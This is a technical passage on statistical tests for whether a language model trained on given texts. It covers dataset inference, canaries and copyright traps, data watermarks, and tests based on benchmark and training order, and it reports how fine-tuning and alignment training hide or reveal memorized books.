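| StackExchange | 0.0066 |

Unused arXiv papers and unused StackExchange posts differ by 0.0355, more than the 0.0232 that training on an arXiv paper adds. So when StackExchange posts served as the non-members, the test by Banaei and colleagues flagged sets of 13 unused arXiv papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Some of this spillover from other documents may come from differences in how the two runs used their hardware, but the largest shift was in the source with the most text.

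Larger samples cannot correct for differences between the suspect and held-out texts that are unrelated to membership. If these differences amount to b standard deviations, the test statistic for a collection the model was not trained on is centered on b√n instead of zero, where n is the number of pairs. With b = 0.1, which would be hard to notice, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag the collection about 10% of the time with 13 pairs, 26% with 100 and 94% with 1,000.

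Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the suspect and held-out sets come from the same author. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts from one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450. They then drew both the suspect set and the held-out set from the unused posts. Dataset inference wrongly flagged the suspect set as training data in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or lower. A classifier given only the text could barely distinguish the two sets, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.586.

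The researchers blame differences in topic between posts. They took between 5 and 25 excerpts from each post, and the gap tended to widen as they took more. The t-test probably added to the error by treating every excerpt as independent. If scores from the same post have a correlation of just 0.1, taking 25 excerpts per post multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of about 19%. An inspector can avoid that part of the error by averaging each document's excerpts before the t-test and keeping them all in the same A or B part. The number of documents then determines the test's power, regardless of their length.

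Even official training and test splits, which many benchmarks provide, can differ in distribution and produce false positives, according to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026).

### Held-out texts from a generator

Most owners have no suitable unpublished text, so Zhao and colleagues generate the held-out set. They cut the suspect documents into sequences of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on some of them. They then give the model the beginning of each remaining sequence and have it generate an ending. They use the real endings as the suspect set and the generated endings as the held-out set, so each real ending has a counterpart with the same context.

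The method of generation strongly affects how easily a classifier can tell generated text from real text. A small classifier could distinguish GPT-4 paraphrases from real text with an AUC of 0.990, partly because the paraphrases used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" too often. For endings from the fine-tuned generator, the AUC was 0.522.

Even that small difference causes false positives, so they train two classifiers to separate real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses membership scores from the model under test. If the model was trained on the suspect documents, those scores should help the second classifier, so they use a t-test to check whether it outperforms the first. On the blog posts, the scores raised AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 when the suspect posts were members (p = 0.01), and from 0.538 to 0.539 when they were not (p = 0.13).

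Another test used 16 sources from the Pile and a Pythia model with a billion weights. All 16 member sets had p-values of 0.04 or lower, and no non-member set had a p-value below the chosen threshold of 0.05. But four non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the threshold of 0.1 used for the original language-model test would have wrongly identified them as training data.

A large language model may be good at recognizing machine-written text, which is often unusually predictable, so its scores could improve the second classifier even if the model never trained on the suspect documents. The method partly guards against this by preventing the classifier from counting a high loss as evidence of membership. An inspector could also repeat the test on a model that certainly did not train on the documents. If that model's scores also improve the classifier, the original improvement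 is not evidence of membership.

Researchers are also trying to do without held-out text altogether, as in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026).

### Tests that use only the model's answers

Some developers give inspectors text output but no token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this situation, aimed at question-and-answer datasets used in fine-tuning. The paper reports that fine-tuning makes a model reproduce some answers almost exactly. For example, one dataset answers "What is a verb?" with an odd example about a dog joining a person on a bike ride. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an ordinary definition before fine-tuning on this dataset and included the dog afterwards.

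Matching answers alone are weak evidence, since many questions have an obvious answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo closely matched the dataset on 135 of 1,773 questions about a supplied passage before fine-tuning, and on 151 afterwards. The researchers therefore take five open models that were not trained on the dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They keep only the questions for which fine-tuning moved all five models' answers much closer to the dataset's. If the model under test answers more like the fine-tuned copies than the originals on most of those questions, they conclude that its developer used the dataset.

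Across four datasets, this rule correctly classified all 80 models trained on them and all 80 trained on unrelated data. A harder trial used half of each dataset as the suspect set and tested models fine-tuned on the other half. The rule wrongly flagged 5 of these 100 models, and adding more reference models corrected three of the errors. Rewriting the answers with GPT-4o did not hide the use of a dataset. However, for every dataset, the rule missed some models trained on only a random half of it, including three of ten for each of two datasets.

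The rule decides by majority and gives no p-value, so an inspector cannot lower its false-positive rate by choosing a stricter threshold from a formula. It is also limited to data the inspector can imitate by fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned half of the 80 member models themselves, with three or four passes over the dataset, and the trials don't show whether the method would detect text that a model was trained on only once, during pretraining.

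### Which documents were used

A positive result for a collection does not show which of its documents the developer used. To name some of them, an inspector can calculate a p-value for each document by ranking it against known non-members, then use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of errors. With N documents and a chosen limit q, the inspector finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/N and names the k documents with the smallest p-values. When the procedure's assumptions hold, on average no more than a share q of the named documents are non-members. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also ranks documents against known non-members and gives this kind of guarantee, provided the known non-members come from the same distribution as the non-members among the suspects.

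In the OLMo experiment, with q set at 5% and half of the candidates members, the procedure flagged none of the 4,832 members when it used the plain difference from the twin as the score. Dividing each score by an estimate of its noise let it flag 54 members, along with three non-members. When only 5% of the candidates were members, it flagged essentially none. The inspector could therefore have strong evidence that a developer used a collection and still be unable to point with confidence to a single document in it.

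## Tests whose error rate comes from randomization

The p-values for single documents and for collections mostly come from comparing suspect texts with texts the model did not train on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no such comparison can support an accusation against the developer of a large commercial model. An accuser must show that the test rarely flags innocent developers, and in their view nobody can measure how often it does.

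### Why the false-positive rate is hard to know

Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who has collected a dataset that includes a text x. The developer flips a coin to decide whether to delete x, then trains a model f. The false-positive rate is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | the developer deleted x],

where T is the membership score and S is the set of scores that the test counts as evidence of training. The probability covers all the models that the developer might have trained without x, so estimating it means training many of them. Researchers can do that with small models of their own, as the LiRA experiments did. An outsider can't do it for a commercial model, because the rest of the dataset and the training recipe are secret and each run costs too much.

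Testers therefore keep the one model they have and vary the text instead, which can give the wrong false positive rate (FPR). Suppose that a model that did not train on x is equally likely to have a loss of 0 or 1 on x, but always has a loss of 1 on other unseen texts. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its FPR appears to be zero, even though it wrongly flags x half the time.

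Better comparison texts solve only part of the problem. A tester can compare documents from just before the model's cutoff date with documents from just after it, since they differ little in age. But the result doesn't show whether the model trained on older documents, and if the developer scraped the site a year before the cutoff, none of the documents from just before the cutoff was in the training data. A tester can also compare a published text with its author's unpublished drafts, as Maini and colleagues proposed, but publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues suppose that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that trained on Wikipedia and never saw the novels would still find the published text more probable than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison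 would require replacing Harry Potter with Leo Osborne across the web and training the model again.

Membership scores still have some value despite this objection, but their p-values depend on an assumption about the comparison texts that the tester has to defend case by case and can't prove. The OLMo experiment avoided this problem because its p-value came from coin flips made before training. In several other tests, someone also makes a random choice before training, and the inspector later checks whether the model's outputs depend on it.

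### Random canaries

Suppose a news site hides a random nine-digit number, called a canary, in an article's page code, where readers won't see it. An inspector later measures the model's loss on the canary and on numbers the site could have drawn but didn't. If the model never trained on the article, nothing distinguishes the canary from the unused numbers, so its loss is equally likely to have any rank among theirs.

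If the canary has the lowest loss among 1,000 candidates (itself and 999 unused numbers), the p-value is 0.001. If it has the seventh lowest, the p-value is 0.007. To reach a p-value of one in a million, the inspector has to score a million candidates.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule that a test has an FPR of at most k/N if it flags the canary when it ranks in the top k of N candidates. For any fixed model, at most k candidates can be in the top k. The owner drew the canary without regard to the model, and each candidate had a 1/N chance of being drawn, so the chance that the owner drew one of those k is at most k/N. This holds for every model the developer might have trained, even one that behaves oddly on a particular candidate, so the inspector doesn't need to train any of them or know what else was in the data.

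The proof requires that the owner draw the canary uniformly at random and that the choice not influence anything else in the training data. A meaningless hidden string meets the second condition because nobody will quote it or write about it, but the name of a novel's hero does not.

In a dispute, the owner must also show that it chose the canary before anyone could test the model. Otherwise, the owner could score a thousand strings on the finished model and present the best one as its canary. Depositing the string with a third party before publication would rule this out.

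A canary proves only that the developer trained on the string. The inspector has to infer that the developer also trained on the rest of the document.

### Copyright traps

Randomization guarantees a low false-positive rate, but the test has no power unless the model has learned something about the canary. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, measured how much repetition that takes. They worked with the team training CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights, and planted made-up passages called traps in 7,500 public-domain books. The model trained on 3 trillion tokens and saw each book twice. On books without traps, two existing membership tests had AUCs of only 0.513 and 0.524.

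The researchers generated the traps and the non-member passages in the same way, using Llama 2 7B. The table shows the AUC of their best score, a passage's loss under CroissantLLM divided by its loss under Llama 2 7B.

| Copies in the book | 25-token trap | 50-token trap | 100-token trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
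| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Meeus and colleagues do not calculate p-values, but their results can be used to estimate how well a ranking test would work. At an AUC of 0.748, an unused passage outranks the trap about a quarter of the time, so the trap would rank around 250th of 1,000 on average, which is almost no evidence. An owner with several books could plant a different trap in each and pool the scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.748 corresponds to a difference of about 0.94 standard deviations. By the formula used for the OLMo pairs, the owner would then need seven books for 80% power at an FPR of 5%, or 25 books if each contained 100 copies of its trap instead of 1,000.

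For 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Reducing the model's weights to 4-bit precision lowered the overall AUC only from 0.748 to 0.697.

Repeating a strange passage a thousand times would ruin a printed book, so the method suits websites better. The researchers hid a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it. The main danger is deduplication. Developers often remove duplicate documents, which does not affect the traps, but some also remove repeated passages within and across documents, which would delete nearly every copy. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of each trap instead of exact copies.

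Some designs use a standard formula instead of the ranking. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compares the log-probabilities of planted canaries with those of matched controls, using a t-test that allows the two groups to have different variances. It converts the p-value to a z-score and flags the model if the score is above 1.645 for an FPR of 5%, or above 2.326 for 1%. These thresholds are accurate only for large samples. They also require the owner to have chosen at random which strings to plant and which to keep as controls. Otherwise the test is another comparison with non-members, and Zhang and colleagues' objection applies.

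### Watermarks across a collection

An owner with many documents can put the same random mark in all of them, so that no single document needs many copies. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) developed this approach in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. The owner draws a secret random seed, uses it to alter every document, and publishes only the altered versions. To test a model, the owner draws many new seeds and calculates the model's loss on the mark each would produce. The p-value is the share of these unused marks with a lower loss than the real mark, and it is justified in the same way as the canary ranking.

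The simplest mark is a string of random characters at the end of each document. A model that assigns equal probability to each of the 100 possible characters has an expected loss of ln 100, or 4.6 nats per character. If unused strings have an average loss of 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a planted string with a loss of 4.2 is four standard deviations below the average (Z = −4). Making the string four times as long would halve the standard deviation, because the loss is averaged over more characters, so the same loss of 4.2 would give Z = −8.

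In experiments with small models, marking more documents lowered the loss on the planted string, though marking more than about 200 brought little further gain. Longer strings kept strengthening the test because they reduced the variation among unused strings. When the researchers kept the number of marked documents at 256 and enlarged the training set, the mark became harder to detect in a model with 70 million weights, but detection hardly changed in one with 410 million.

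The second mark replaces some letters with characters from other alphabets that look identical on screen but give the model different tokens. The stronger version makes a separate random choice for each word in the vocabulary, and it was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. Unlike random strings, it weakened when several owners used the method independently, because the model was then trained on most of the possible spellings of common words.

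Wei and colleagues also detected random strings that nobody had planted as marks. Programmers often post hashes, which are random-looking codes of fixed length computed from a file. They took hashes from StackExchange pages in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on newly generated codes of the same length. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred at least 90 times. The longest hashes, with 128 characters, could reach ten standard deviations after 12 occurrences, while the shortest, with 32 characters, had to occur more than 100 times to give a strong result.

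Twelve copies of a hash in BLOOM left a much clearer trace than 1,000 copies of a trap in CroissantLLM. BLOOM has about 135 times as many weights and was trained on roughly an eighth as much text. Hashes are also less predictable than generated prose. The placement of the copies probably mattered too. All the copies of a trap were in one book, and Wei and colleagues found that two long hashes with many occurrences gave weak results because most of the copies were in the same document.

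Hashes let an inspector apply a randomization test to some old web pages whose owners took no precautions. But a hash can appear on many sites, so finding one doesn't identify the source, and most documents contain none. The main weakness of planted marks is that a developer can destroy the evidence by stripping hidden text or converting lookalike letters to ordinary ones, even if only to clean the data.

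### The order of a benchmark

A benchmark's creator may have already made the random choice by shuffling the questions before publication. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to detect models that trained on test questions. Shuffling makes the benchmark exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely before publication. A model that never saw the benchmark is therefore no more likely to give a high probability to the published order than to any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

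The simplest form of the test calculates the log-probability of the whole benchmark in its published order and in m random orders. If c of the random orders score higher, the p-value is (c + 1)/(m + 1). With 99 random orders, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion passes over the benchmark.

To get smaller p-values, Oren and colleagues split the benchmark into consecutive blocks. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability over random orders from the log-probability of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the mean difference is above zero. Suppose there are 50 blocks, and the differences have a mean of 0.5 nats and a standard deviation of 1 nat. The t-statistic is 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5, and the p-value is below 0.001. Fifty random orders per block are enough, because the published order only needs to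 have a consistently higher log-probability than the average random order.

The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20 billion tokens that included ten shuffled test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The block test gave p-values of 0.16, 0.48 and 0.46 for the three sets that appeared once, and below 10⁻¹⁰ for all seven that appeared ten or more times. In a further experiment, the test needed about four copies of a set to detect it reliably.

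They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. With about 30 tests, a value that low would appear by chance around 3% of the time. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every 7-billion-weight model it tested except the base version of Gemma.

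Such findings depend on the assumption that the published order was random. Many benchmark creators never shuffled their questions, or didn't say whether they had. If related questions are next to each other, any capable model will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues encountered this problem with MMLU, a collection of 57 exams. On 14 of them, the test flagged either GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or a model trained only on biomedical papers. Running the test on a model that can't have trained on the benchmark is a useful check, but it can't prove that the order was random. A developer can also avoid detection by shuffling the questions before training.

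### The order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so its order is a random choice among many possibilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a model's log-likelihoods depend on that order. They designed the test for a developer who suspects that someone else's model derives from its own, but an inspector can use it to check a declared corpus if the model's developer discloses the order.

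The test works because a model partly forgets each text as training continues, so the texts it saw last tend to keep the largest gains in log-likelihood. In an example from Potts (2026), *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, OLMo 2 7B's loss on an inserted text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the rest of the 200 steps measured. Potts, one of the test's developers, compares a model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of earlier writing show under the latest text.

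Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that later data has more influence on a model. An earlier paper led by Biderman, which introduced the Pythia models in 2023, had found that memorized passages were spread evenly through training, which suggested that order didn't matter. Potts thinks that paper missed the smaller changes in log-likelihood because it counted a passage as memorized only if the model reproduced it exactly.

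**The statistic.** Let tᵢ be the position of text xᵢ in the training order. The test calculates the Spearman correlation ρ between the positions and the model's log-likelihoods. This measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of texts and dᵢ is the difference between a text's two ranks. Suppose five texts entered training one after another, and their log-likelihoods exceed those from a reference model by 0.010, 0.008, 0.013, 0.015 and 0.021 nats per token. Ranked from lowest to highest, these gains are 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 4th and 5th. Two ranks differ from the training order by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least that high, so the p-value is 5/120, or 0.042.

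With many texts, the test can be run without listing the orders, because if the model is independent of the shuffle, ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)) follows a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Most correlations in the experiments were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but even 0.01 over a million texts gives a t-statistic of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

The test doesn't need non-members because it compares training texts only with each other. The shuffle ensures that early and late texts don't differ systematically in topic, date or style. An inspector can use a random sample of the texts without affecting the false-positive rate.

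**The reference model.** Subtracting the log-likelihood under a reference model cuts the number of texts needed by about a factor of ten. The reference must be independent of the order under test, and it works best if it resembles the model. For Pythia 6.9B trained on deduplicated data, a test on 20 million tokens gave these results:

| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0079 |
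| Pythia 160M | 0.0012 |
| Pythia 1B | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pythia 6.9B, trained on the full data in another order | 8.0 × 10⁻²⁰ |

A poor reference weakens the test but can't cause false positives, as long as it is independent of the training order. The test might still detect little in a run like OLMo's mid-training stage, where early and late documents left about equally strong traces.

### Results on derivative models

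Kuditipudi and colleagues tested about 40 models that others had made from Pythia and OLMo by fine-tuning, training on preferences or averaging the weights of several versions. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for 25 of the 29 Pythia derivatives. The other four came from the smallest base models in the test. Fine-tuning had also badly damaged three of them, raising their loss on pretraining data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. All 12 OLMo derivatives had p-values below 10⁻⁴, and nine were below 10⁻¹³.

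| Model | Order tested | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B after preference training | Its base model's | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| Pythia 6.9B after instruction training | Its base model's | 4.8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Its base model's | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Its base model's | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B fine-tuned by LinguaCustodia | Its base model's | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, an unrelated model | Pythia's | 0.23 |

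The test could still detect the training order after further passes over reshuffled data. After its first epoch (one full pass), OLMo 7B trained on another 544 billion tokens, but the first epoch's order gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. A later version of OLMo trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, and the p-value was below 10⁻⁴, though the test then needed 256 million tokens of text. In a tiny model trained on children's stories for ten epochs, the test could generally detect the orders of the last four or five epochs.

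An inspector who can't see token probabilities can estimate them by giving the model the start of a training text and checking whether it produces the text's next token. With three million such prompts and one answer to each, the p-value for OLMo 7B was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

The researchers also tried using only text that a model had already produced. One method counted phrases that the text shared with each batch of training data, but it needed several hundred thousand tokens to give any useful signal. A stronger method compares the text's likelihood under the original model with its likelihood under copies that saw the training data in a different order during the last stage of training. For OLMo 2 7B, this method gave a median p-value of 0.0014 with 640 tokens, but it requires the tester to have the retrained copies.

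Tests without randomization can need fewer resources, but they are less reliable. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran an earlier test that compares models by how often their outputs match. It wrongly declared two Pythia models related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The two had been trained separately on similar data, and their outputs matched more often than one model's outputs matched those of its own fine-tuned version. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee compared log-probabilities across 182 models and separated derivatives from similar models with AUCs of 0.85 to 1.00. They recommend their method for screening but say it can't establish which model another derives from.

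### A mislabeled Pythia model

The order test has exposed what appears to be a false statement about training data. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, trained one set of models on the full Pile and another on a deduplicated version, each in its own random order. Its page for the model *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023) lists the deduplicated Pile as the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested that model and got a p-value of 0.91 against the order of the deduplicated data and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ against the order of the full data.

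The high p-value is informative here, though high p-values usually aren't, because the test clearly had enough power. An earlier release of the same model gave a p-value of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ for the deduplicated order, and the current 1.4B and 12B models gave 5.4 × 10⁻²³ and 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸. The researchers conclude that the model on the page is probably mislabeled. Many people had used it to study how models learn, apparently without noticing.

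This error would have been hard to find with an ordinary membership test. Deduplication only removes texts, so every text in the deduplicated Pile is also in the full one and would be a member whichever version EleutherAI had used. The two versions were shuffled independently, so the order of the texts could distinguish between them.

### Who must control the random choice

All these tests need someone to act, or keep records, before the inspector sees the model.

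| Test | Random choice | Who makes it, and when | What the inspector needs later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary or trap | Which string goes into a document | The owner, before publication | The string and the list or method it came from |
| Data watermark | The seed that determines the mark | The owner, before publication | The seed and the marking program |
| Benchmark order | The order of the questions | The benchmark's creator, before publication | Evidence that the published order was random |
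| Training order | The order of the texts | The developer, before training | The texts and their positions |

In the first two tests, the developer must not learn the string or seed that the owner deposits with a third party, because they could use it to remove the marks.

In the order test, the developer supplies the training order, and a dishonest developer could fake it by sorting any set of texts by the finished model's log-likelihood relative to a reference model. The correlation would then be perfect even if the model had never seen the texts. The p-value is therefore meaningful only if the developer committed to the order before training, for example by giving the inspector the shuffled list or a cryptographic hash of it. Having the inspector choose the random seed for the shuffle would be safer still.

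Developers may not want to disclose everything they trained on. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the relative order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. An inspector could use the same approach to check declared sources one at a time, since a source listed but never used should show no correlation with its supposed order.

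## What fine-tuning, alignment and quantization leave

The order test found traces of pretraining in most of the Pythia models that other people had fine-tuned. But a model often stops reproducing a passage after its developer fine-tunes it, trains it to behave as an assistant or stores its weights at lower precision. In many cases the evidence is still in the weights, so an inspector who reads only the model's answers might wrongly conclude that it is gone.

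### Three ways a passage can disappear

Later training may have overwritten the trace, so that the model assigns the passage no higher probability than similar text it never trained on. The trace may instead remain in the token probabilities without showing in the output, for example because training has made the model more likely to begin its response differently. Or the model may still generate the passage, but a separate output filter blocks it before the user sees it.

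Token probabilities distinguish a passage that later training has overwritten from one it has only hidden. Suppose a base model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.97. After assistant training, the model tends to open with an apology, so the probability of the passage's first token drops to 0.001, but the other 49 stay at 0.97 given the preceding text. Greedy extraction now fails, and so does probabilistic extraction, because the whole passage has a probability of about 0.02%, below the usual threshold of 0.1%. But the passage's log-likelihood is −0.17 nats per token, compared with −0.69 for text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5. If later training had overwritten the passage, its log-likelihood would have fallen to the level of comparable unseen text.

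A filter doesn't change the weights, so an inspector can avoid it by running the model outside the company's own service. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) encountered a filter in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some books, the service returned an empty response with a code for recitation, the book's title, and the positions where the match began and ended. They infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that serves the model. This is weak evidence that Google trained Gemini on the books, because it could have indexed them only for the filter.

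### Fine-tuning

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, measured how much training data could be extracted from StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code, before and after fine-tuning. They drew 1,000 samples of Java code from the pretraining data, each 300 tokens long and with more than three duplicates there. They gave the model up to 250 tokens of each sample and checked whether greedy decoding produced the last 50 exactly. Then they fine-tuned the model for three epochs on 20,000 other Java files, from projects whose licenses had kept them out of StarCoder2's pretraining data. The researchers excluded any test sample that also appeared in these files, so that fine-tuning could not train the model on the test samples again.

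The largest model, with 15 billion weights, reproduced 54.9% of the samples before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterwards. These samples were all duplicates, so the rate before fine-tuning would be much lower for ordinary pretraining text.

Greedy extraction can fail over a single token, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the trace fine-tuning overwrote. Suppose one token in a 50-token suffix falls from a probability of 0.52 to 0.40 while a rival rises to 0.45. Greedy decoding now picks the rival, and the exact match fails. But the probability of the whole suffix has fallen by only 23%, and its log-likelihood by about 0.005 nats per token. An inspector with access to token probabilities would barely notice the change. The OLMo experiment used token probabilities, and the average effect of training on a document was still 89% of its original size after the full post-training recipe.

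Salerno and colleagues also sorted 2,000 extractable samples by hand. The models were most likely to have memorized license notices and "data carriers" (code that mainly holds data). Fine-tuning removed the license notices most readily, while the data carriers remained extractable. Losing the license notices matters little to an inspector, because the same notice appears in many projects and can't show which one the developer used.

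The fine-tuning data could also be extracted, and more of it came from smaller models than from larger ones. Duplicates and longer prefixes made extraction easier. So a developer who fine-tunes a model to hide its training on one corpus may leave clearer evidence of its training on another.

Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Pappu and others of code-completion models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. Pappu and others found that models could still retain memorized pretraining data after this later stage, but memorized much less of the data used in the stage itself.

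### Text that alignment training hides

Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions and decline some requests, such as requests to recite a novel. Liu and colleagues tested whether models still retain the text of such books after this training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. In the main experiment, all the fine-tuning prose came from books by Haruki Murakami. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 51 books by 32 other authors and sampled 100 responses to each summary. Because the fine-tuning data didn't include these books, any long passage from them in the responses must have come from earlier training.

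Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never matched more than 26 consecutive words of any test book. Afterwards, it produced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*. The table gives GPT-4o's results for five books. Coverage is the percentage of a book's words that fall within at least one match of five words or more, counting matches from all responses together.

| Book | Longest match before (words) | Longest match after (words) | Matches over 20 words, after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
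|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games* | 15 | 467 | 485 | 9.8 | 79.2 |
| *Coraline* | 11 | 394 | 249 | 7.9 | 91.9 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 13 | 354 | 106 | 4.8 | 53.8 |
| *The Client* | 15 | 20 | 0 | 7.7 | 47.2 |
| *Beach Read* | 13 | 17 | 0 | 7.2 | 38.0 |

The choice of Murakami made little difference. Five random pairings of a training author with a test author gave similar results, and so did fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and testing on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

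In Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger open model, coverage was 92.0% in the base model, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after instruction training, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Instruction training therefore can't have overwritten everything that disappeared from the output. The recovery was incomplete, either because some text was gone or because the fine-tuning failed to bring it out. Meta publishes both the base and instruction-trained weights, so an inspector could find out which by comparing the log-likelihoods of the same books under each.

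### The dispute over coverage

Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. In September 2026, Cooper argued that the procedure behind these coverage figures is not a valid measure of memorization.

Part of the objection is that five words is far below the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Pooled short matches aren't strong evidence unless someone measures how many would occur without training on the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found coverage between 20% and 51% but no response with a match of more than 20 words to the passage requested. One of these is GPT-4o's result for *The Client*, where coverage is close to that of *Between the World and Me* but the longest match grew by only five words.

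The prompts may also have supplied some of the wording. Each summary is about half as long as the original passage, names the characters and keeps the sentences in order. Liu and colleagues discard stretches of five or more words that a response shares with its prompt, but this would miss a match like the one in Cooper's example about Frodo and Sam. Cooper also found that the released code instructs GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in the order given.

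Cooper's remedy is the usual control of running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. None of the 81 test books can serve as this control, because they all came out before the models' cutoff dates.

The latest version of the paper doesn't cite this critique, but it includes some checks that bear on it. One estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers scored responses to summaries of one book against an unrelated book and found an average coverage of 11.1%. In the real tests, coverage averaged 35.2% when a model had trained on other books by the same author and 48.5% when it had trained on Murakami. Chance matches between unrelated texts therefore explain only part of the coverage. But this check can't detect wording supplied by the prompt, because the summary describes a different book from the one used for scoring. The true false-positive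 level must be higher than 11%, by an amount nobody has measured.

The paper now also breaks coverage down by the length of the match:

| Length of match (words) | Fine-tuned on Murakami | Fine-tuned on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Multiplying these shares by the average coverage shows that matches of 50 words or more cover roughly 2.7% of a typical book in the Murakami experiment and 0.6% in the other. The percentage is far higher for a few books. For GPT-4o, such matches cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*.

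The researchers also checked whether what the summaries reveal is related to what the models produce. On average, a summary contains 57% of the names in its passage and 20% of the other substantial words. Over 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlation between this overlap and the longest match was always within 0.09 of zero. This supports the evidence from long matches but provides little support for the short ones, because the researchers correlated overlap with the longest match and not with coverage.

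The two sides also interpret one of the fine-tuning experiments differently. Liu and colleagues extracted much less of *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning the models on machine-written stories than after fine-tuning them on Woolf. They conclude that fine-tuning on prose from the pretraining data reactivates a model's memorization of other pretraining text. Cooper points out that coverage with the machine-written stories was still 19.4% for GPT-4o, 20.3% for DeepSeek and 28.2% for Gemini, and that literary prose may simply make a model better at turning a summary back into something like the original. The longest matches with the machine-written stories were 18 words for GPT-4o, 64 for Gemini and 90 for DeepSeek, so even this fine-tuning produced some text that is hard to explain by chance.

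Neither side disputes the long matches. Cooper considers it effectively impossible for a model to reassemble 200 consecutive words from a summary. Many of the longer matches also come from a part of the book the prompt did not summarize, including 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words. When DeepSeek was given a summary of one discussion of dignity in *The Remains of the Day*, it reproduced a long stretch of a later discussion.

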